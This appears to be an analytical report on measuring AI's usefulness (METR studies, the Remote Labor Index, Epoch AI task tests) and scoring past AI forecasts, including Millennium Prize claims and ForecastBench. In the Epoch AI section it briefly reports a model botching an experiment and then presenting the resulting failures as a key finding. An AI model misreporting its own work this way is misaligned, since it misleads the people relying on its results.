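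The effect also varies between tasks and between people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These differences are fairly modest, but the people and tasks with the most to gain are the most likely to be missing from the data.

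METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, or assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

A developer's refusal to work without AI is some evidence that AI is useful, but not that it speeds up work, since many developers in the first trial also kept using the tool that slowed them down. A tool that makes work slower but less tiring may still be worth using, and task times don't capture that benefit.

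### Working faster and producing more value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. Respondents gave lower figures for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. One version asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

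AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on core work, where AI does not help, and the other half building data dashboards with AI. Without AI, the dashboards would have taken 100 hours and the whole week's output 120, so AI has made the researcher three times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboards and spent all 40 hours on core work. If the dashboards are worth as much as 36 hours of core work, the week's output is worth 56 hours of core work, or 1.4 times what it would have been without AI.

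Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, and they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and both had clearly overstated the gain. Enthusiasts may also be overrepresented in the sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

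Respondents also estimated the change in the value of their work over time, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial was under way in March 2025, and it found that experienced developers were slower with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But people who rely on workers' own reports will probably date AI's usefulness earlier than people who wait for a measured gain.

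### Paid projects, from 2.5% to 41.3%

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do a whole job for a client without a person's help. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with Scale Labs. The index consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, including product designs, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

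When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

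Better models account for only part of the rise. By mid-2026, the testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They had also added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. How much of the gain came from this set-up hardly matters for dating when AI becomes useful, because a paying client could use the same one.

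The effort of checking AI's work matters a great deal, and the index shows that checking can be difficult. In one project, the client wanted photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed, which a client would have noticed only by opening the model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, but the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while people had put it at 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress but not to decide whether a piece of work was good enough.

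AI's automation rate can rise without AI becoming more useful to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, regards the gain on the index as proof that the model can do work that AI could not do before, but finds it not appreciably better for most everyday purposes than Opus 5.5, which scored about half as much. Someone who mainly needs help with emails has had useful AI for some time and gains little from the new model.

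### Work that does not meet an employer's standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and reached a much less favourable conclusion. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders checked the work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of their results.

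For the second round, in November, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

A model can score well on average and still finish no tasks, because one serious fault is enough to spoil a piece of work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model will meet all ten 1% of the time. At 82% it will do so 14% of the time, and at 95% it will do so 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model could improve for a long time without finishing anything and then quite suddenly start to finish most tasks.

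Some of the faults were basic errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 put so much information into a graphic that it was hard to read, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow.

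Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why there were no passes. It had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will only include work that AI cannot yet do, even if AI takes over much of the staff's work.

AI can also be useful without meeting Epoch AI's standard. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements can be worth having if an employee can find and fix its faults faster than they could do the task from scratch. Hong and colleagues say that such drafts can help, but that a person still has to evaluate them and fix each mistake. The test shows that AI cannot replace the employee on these tasks, but it did not measure how long the checking and fixing take, so it does not show whether AI already saves the employee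 time.

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested the best available agents on a set of tasks from Ho's own job for *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade. This kind of forecast is unusually easy to check, because the forecaster also does the work and can repeat the test with every new model.

### Use across the whole economy

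The broadest measure of use is the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, which LEAP's experts also forecast. Researchers estimate it from workers' own reports. If users and non-users work equally long hours, the calculation is

share of work hours assisted = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours in which they use it

If 40% of workers used AI for 10% of their hours, for example, AI would be used in 4% of all working hours. The best estimate for November 2024 is also 4%, but it is very uncertain because few people track how many minutes they spend with a chatbot. Use has grown since then. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, though this alone does not show how many working hours it covers.

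Hours of use are a poor measure of benefit. Suppose AI assists 4% of work hours, and the same work would have taken 25% longer without it. AI then saves only 1% of the original work hours, and the benefit is smaller if workers spend some of the saved time on things of little value. A gain that small is easy to miss in a company's accounts, which may help explain why so few executives report any effect on productivity even though most of their firms use AI.

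According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. A worker who asks AI for an outline and then writes the report adds a few minutes to total hours of AI use but nothing to a count of automated tasks. AI would seem to have become useful to this worker years ago by the first measure, but not yet by the second.

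### One automation rate and three dates

The formula for hours saved, p × T − c, turns the automation rates into dates for usefulness if p is the automation rate. Suppose three clients have projects that would each take a person ten hours (T), but the clients need different amounts of time to check the result (c). Each cell shows the average number of hours a client saves per project by trying AI first:

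| Time needed to check | October 2025 (2.5%) | Mid-2026 (15.8%) | November 2026 (41.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | −0.8 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 hours | −2.8 | −1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 hours | −4.8 | −3.4 | −0.9 |

AI became useful by mid-2026 for the first client and by November for the second, and it is not useful yet for the third. All three have the same models and the same chance of success. They would give different dates only because they take different amounts of time to recognise good work.

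The chance of success also varies greatly between fields. The Center for AI Safety found that current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music or test a video game while playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer, unlike on METR's software tasks, so a time horizon measured on software is a poor guide to when AI will be able to transcribe music. An illustrator and a music transcriber could reasonably disagree about whether AI is useful now.

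People in the same profession can give different answers about when AI will be useful, depending on whether they are thinking of a task or the whole job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick (2026) says that Fable 5.2 almost meets the standard of being "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. A doctor whose AI scribe saves 48 seconds per consultation already has a useful tool for writing notes. If asked when AI will be useful in medicine, the same doctor could also correctly answer "not yet" when thinking of examining patients.

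## How forecasts that have come due turned out

Many forecasts about AI have come due, and AI reached the milestones in others years earlier than predicted. Forecasters who gave probabilities or ranges mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, while several famous public predictions were too early. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

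### Scoring a forecast

Calibration can be judged only over many questions. Even a good 80% range should miss the outcome one time in five, so one miss doesn't show that a range was bad. One hit is also weak evidence that a range was good, since a very wide range will contain almost any outcome. An example of a single hit is Cotra's January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon, which had a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The November figure was 27 hours.

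LEAP scores forecasts of events that either happen or don't by their squared error, called the Brier score, so lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If such events happen one time in ten, as the forecast implies, the scores average 0.09. Someone with no knowledge who answers 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 has done worse than that.

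### AI results in a 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The answers to 38 of these were known when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

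Four of the results concerned AI. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts. The fourth result was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, which AI systems reached in July 2025. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened:

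| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The benchmark figures presumably give the probability that each group assigned to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because results should be better than expected as often as worse. Both groups' figures were well below 50%, although the experts came close on QuALITY.

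If we treat the four results as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' Brier scores average 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. These scores are a little unfair, because the results determined which events to score. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.33 on events chosen this way, so both groups did badly even by that easier standard.

Although the experts had an advantage on some questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions in the tournament. Participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that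 year, while the experts had expected 600,000.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

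An earlier contest, described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), gave a different ranking. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had skilled forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The forecasters expected too little progress, but AI experts expected even less. Which group forecasts AI better may therefore depend on the year and on who takes part.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

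For its survey, the website AI Digest asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and its posts on X. They were mainly early in their careers and expected rapid progress, with half of them predicting human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results together with the organisers:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
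|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
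| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was about right on benchmarks overall, although two results were well above it. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low and later ones were somewhat too high, so the combined median fell between them.

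Revenue is a more direct measure of AI's usefulness than benchmark scores are. AI revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many survey participants expected it to double or triple in a year, to $19.2 billion at most. It grew 4.8-fold. These participants underestimated customer spending even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. The survey showed them a slightly outdated revenue figure, but that explains only part of the error.

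Participants could also give 80% ranges, and across the seven measures in the table about 77% of those ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. The share varied a lot between questions, from about 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue, for example. Everyone's range for a question is judged against the same outcome, so one surprise can make most of a group look overconfident.

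### LEAP forecasts that AI overtook

Most of the LEAP experts' forecasts are for 2026 to 2040, but AI has already reached some of the levels they expected in 2030. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' paper expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought it would reach 90% by then. Todd reports that it had scored 94% by September 2026.

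Forecasters also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on its most difficult section in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Todd reports a score of 53% for the end of 2025. By either figure, AI reached the level expected for 2030 within weeks of the survey.

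Both scores may be correct. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight would give 53%, so a later model or a different set of problems could explain the difference. The reader also notes that the four best earlier models solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those models had together, a smaller gain than the rise from 7% to 33% suggests.

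The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon suggest one reason why people underestimated the pace of progress. When LEAP asked in April 2026, the horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes.

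Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. The experts' median matches that trend, though they may not have done this calculation. By 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would have taken it to about 7.5 hours by December. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, admits to a similar mistake on earlier questions. After progress sped up in 2024, Todd often predicted a pace halfway between the old and new ones in case the change didn't last.

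Todd also misjudged how percentage scores grow. If a score doubles steadily, it rises from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to rise from 2% to 4%, not from 10% to 12%. Someone who adds two points each time will expect years of slow progress just before the score starts to rise quickly. The doubling has to slow as a score nears 100%, but many of these forecasts started from very low scores.

Use of AI also grew faster than expected, though the error was smaller. Most panellists expected generative AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the measured share was 5.7%. Superforecasters predicted OpenAI and Anthropic together would have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

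### The Millennium Prize Problems

The largest errors concerned mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them. In August and September 2025 LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these answers from the experts:

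| By the end of | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

Superforecasters had almost the same median for 2030. AI researchers in ESPAI's December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for solving such a problem. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 for a stricter event, in which the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result.

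Experts with high forecasts often relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed the remark. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on any of the problems.

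The sceptics also pointed out that a gifted pupil can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a whole career. Several experts believed that solving a Millennium problem would require new concepts, and that language models could only recombine existing ones. Some thought AI would need an entirely different design. Optimists replied that mathematics is easy to verify, and that steady improvement of existing models, combined with proof-checking software, would be enough.

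In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This was about 20 months after Hassabis's remark, so his timing was nearly right, but a rival company solved the problem first. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who had predicted this kind of progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

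The median forecast from the researchers in ESPAI was 29 years, about seventeen times the 21 months AI took. It is harder to say how wrong the LEAP experts were, because a 10% or 20% chance allows for the event, and a quarter of them had considered it at least as likely as not by 2030.

The answer to LEAP's question also depends on more than mathematics. Murphy and colleagues count it as "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports a solution by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. Besides the two-year wait, the institute's rules require general acceptance by mathematicians. In the one earlier case, the wait was seven years.

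The wait affects how forecasts for the end of 2027 will be scored. The median expert gave a 10% chance of "yes". If the Clay Institute follows its usual procedure before reporting, the official answer will be "no", and the median expert will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. If LEAP had asked only whether AI would find a correct proof by then, the same forecast would score 0.81.

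In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2% for 2027 because of the rule's two-year wait. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, and 80% for 2040, mainly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. The 2% alone might make him look sceptical about AI. Todd gave 7% for 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". That is true of the mathematics, but 7% may not be far off as an answer to the question, given the two-year wait.

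The ESPAI survey asks when AI could do something, regardless of what a prize committee decides, so a committee's decision can't explain why its respondents were wrong. Their error is therefore the clearest evidence that AI researchers underestimated AI's mathematical ability. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to do most office work, which is harder to check than a proof.

### Who came closest

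In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress in AI. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. In his view, mainly the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

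Todd is a LEAP panellist who scored his own forecasts and chose which forecasts to discuss. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, the outcome fell within his range for three, and the other two were far too low. He ranked the groups by informed judgement rather than by averaging scores over a fixed list of questions, and the rule about company leaders is even rougher.

The timing of such a comparison also favours people who predicted fast progress. If AI reaches some level in 2026, a forecast of 2030 is already known to be too late, as happened with the FrontierMath forecasts, but no one can know that it was too early until 2030 has passed. The first results from any set of long-range questions will therefore include a larger share of unexpectedly fast progress than the full set. The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions had the same deadline, and its median forecast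 was much closer to the truth on benchmarks.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it describes. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

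Naam looked at research work inside AI companies and reached almost the opposite verdict. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would complete, with 80% success, tasks 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, or about two years of progress at the current pace measured by METR. The scenario was therefore close on overall progress, too low on revenue and far too high on the length of real tasks. People who judge usefulness by what customers pay will rate the scenario more highly than people who judge it by how much work they can hand over to AI.

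### Predictions that came too early

Public predictions have a worse record than Todd's ranking suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent ones. Five had been settled by mid-August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. The misses included three predictions for 2025 by company leaders. Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce.

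A tally of hits and misses counts a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that comes true decades late. Altman's prediction may have been a near miss, since Karpathy says coding agents basically worked starting in December 2025, though whether an agent that writes software has "joined the workforce" depends on the definition. The AI Forecast Ledger also selects the most publicized claims, which are seldom predictions of modest progress, so five results from it can't show how accurate company leaders are in general.

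The fourth missed forecast is the best-known example of a date that was too early. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

Hinton's remark combined a forecast of when software could interpret scans as well as a specialist with a forecast of when hospitals would no longer need the specialist. The second also depends on the rest of the specialist's job, on regulators, and on who is responsible for a mistake. It was the forecast a medical student choosing a career in 2016 needed. Even if Hinton had been exactly right about the software, the advice to stop training radiologists would not have followed.

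Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy have been more accurate so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. In 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, even though he expected rapid technical progress.

Some people may have been right about the economy for the wrong reason. Suppose an economist predicted in early 2025 that AI would hardly affect growth by the end of 2026, because it would remain poor at mathematics and programming. The growth forecast was right, but AI became good at both. Being right about growth does not help the economist decide whether to expect larger effects soon or to conclude that highly capable AI changes the economy more slowly than they had assumed.

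The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. The benchmark results and the small effects on GDP support this, but revenue rose faster than either group expected.

### How much a few related results can show

All four of the tournament's AI results depended on progress in the same language models, so someone who underestimated that progress was likely to get all four wrong. The results are therefore not four separate tests, and we can work out how much this matters from the superforecasters' probabilities.

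If the results were independent, the superforecasters' chance of all four would be the product of the separate chances:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, which would count heavily against the forecasters. If the least likely result, the Olympiad gold medal, guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Good forecasters will occasionally see something that unlikely happen.

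By the same calculation, the experts' forecasts imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four results if the results are independent, and 1 in 12 if they are fully linked. An observer who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts' view of AI progress about 65 times as much as the superforecasters' in the first case, but only about four times as much in the second. The right figure is probably nearer four. These figures also describe each group as a whole and may not match any one person's view.

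New benchmarks would provide little more evidence if they measure the same progress as existing ones. Results on hospitals' use of AI, company profits or driverless cars would provide more, because a forecaster who is right about the models can still be wrong about these outcomes.

Accuracy over a year or two is also a doubtful guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its own staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. The three are evidently good at predicting AI a year ahead, but that does not settle whether AI will transform the economy soon afterwards.

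The AI Futures Project notes that a group whose median date for human-level AI was 2030 forecast benchmark results about right, which would "naively" suggest that such AI is on course for 2030. But the members who expected it later were just as accurate on benchmarks, so the same reasoning supports their dates too. The survey was also a poor test of very late dates, because nine tenths of its participants expected human-level AI by 2040.

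AI researchers have moved their date for human-level AI earlier. Sarma and colleagues regard it as an open question whether they did so because of real progress or out of an old habit of putting it 15 to 25 years ahead. If they were only following a habit, the lead time would stay constant. In ESPAI it fell from about 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, which suggests that researchers did respond to events. But 24 years is within the habitual range, so the next few surveys will be a better test. If the lead time stays near 20 years while AI continues to improve, habit will be the more likely explanation.

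The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will clearly distinguish the two groups only if he has, because they gave the other outcome similar probabilities, 91% and 99%.

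## When AI will match the best human forecasters

Nate Silver, who made his name predicting elections, said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. Researchers were already measuring AI's forecasting skill, so within a year they had evidence about who was right.

### What Silver and Cowen said

Cowen first raised the question in July 2024, in the episode *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler. He asked when an AI could interview Silver for half an hour and then predict the next presidential election better than Silver could. Silver replied that election forecasting was oddly hard, with sparse data and many judgement calls. Cowen then lowered the standard to an AI "as good as one of Phil Tetlock's superforecasters". Cowen guessed three to four years, or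 maybe two. Silver guessed "15 or 20" years.

Cowen and Silver returned to the subject a year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies* (2025). Cowen recalled Silver's estimate as "at least 10 to 15 years", and Silver said that was probably about right. Cowen's own estimate was now one to two years.

| | July 2024 | Dates implied | July 2025 | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
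| Cowen | 2 to 4 years | 2026–2028 | 1 to 2 years | 2026–2027 |
| Silver | 15 or 20 years | 2039–2044 | 10 to 15 years | 2035–2040 |

Silver's dates had shifted to about four years sooner, apparently because Cowen misremembered them. Silver also said AI had progressed slightly less that year than he expected, which would be a reason to move the dates later.

Cowen and Silver may not have meant the same event. Cowen seems to have been thinking of a method that AI could learn, and Silver of a contest against skilled opponents. Cowen thought superforecasters were "not that impressive" and simply had good methods and discipline. He guessed that five of them could bring GPT-5 up to their level by writing it a five-page prompt. Silver said the answer depended on how competitive the exercise was. He contrasted fixed problems, such as those in mathematics contests, with situations that keep changing,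 such as poker, which language models played very badly. He also said that a B+ trader is often on the losing side of a trade. Neither man gave a probability or resolution criteria.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters and the public. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In the first version, *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best model on a set of 200 questions.

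*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the version that the institute released in October 2025. Every two weeks, AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions. Software uses public data to generate half of the questions, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and include whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

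The score is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty. Without the adjustment, nobody could compare the latest models with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024 and answered none of the same questions. For market questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how wrong the market was. For the others, it fits a model in which

raw score = forecaster's average error + question's difficulty + chance

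Suppose, with invented numbers, that superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 2024 questions and a new model scored 0.12 on later ones. Older models that answered both sets scored 0.15 on the first and 0.20 on the second. The later questions therefore seem harder by 0.05, which gives the new model an adjusted score of 0.07, slightly better than the superforecasters'. But the older models may have done worse on the later questions partly because their knowledge was out of date. If the questions were only 0.03 harder, the new model's adjusted score would be 0.09, slightly worse than the superforecasters'.

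These are some of the published scores (lower is better):

| Forecaster | Date of release or forecasts | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.117 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.101 |
| Grok 4.20 (preview) | October 2025 | 0.102 |
| Superforecasters | July 2024 | 0.081 |

Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 points a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters would take 15 months to close. Their fitted line, which need not pass through any one model's score, reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They concluded that Cowen was closer to being right, but warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close.

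The separate trends for the two kinds of question reached parity earlier, in March and June 2026. The combined date was later, presumably because different models led on each kind and a single system has to be good at both to match people overall.

In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) put the gap between Grok and the superforecasters at 0.017 and again estimated that AI would match them in November. Grok scored 0.102, which implies a score of about 0.085 for the superforecasters, compared with 0.081 in October, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Scores can shift this way as more questions resolve, and this shift equals about three months of AI progress.

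### Copying the market

GPT-4.5 did well on market questions partly by copying the market's probability, which the institute shows to each model in the main ranking. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's figures and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Forecasts by models that did not see those figures were improving by 0.036 points a year, faster than the overall trend.

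Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast accurately, but it doesn't help a company whose question no market covers. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any entrant on ForecastBench had improved on the market prices it was given. After adjusting for the number of entrants tested, none of the 527 had. The closest were a system by the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median. If neither clearly beats the market, a tie between them on these questions is weak evidence that the AI has a superforecaster's judgement.

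### The dispute over LEAP's forecasts

In the fifth wave of LEAP, published in February 2026, panellists predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to that description. Many superforecasters who gave early dates had also written that an AI win on this test would mean little. They pointed out that the human score dated from a single exercise in 2024, and that many questions concerned weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Another concern was that the institute keeps testing new systems, so one of them will eventually beat the score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance (1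 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would succeed.

The institute had disclosed all of this. It said in its post that the significance of the milestone was debated, and it gave the reasons in the full report, published alongside. Good Judgment described the institute as transparent about its methods. The objection to "bullish" is fair, since expecting AI to pass a test is different from expecting it to replace superforecasters, but the objection does not change the dates they gave.

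### The claim of parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to combine them. On market questions, it was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

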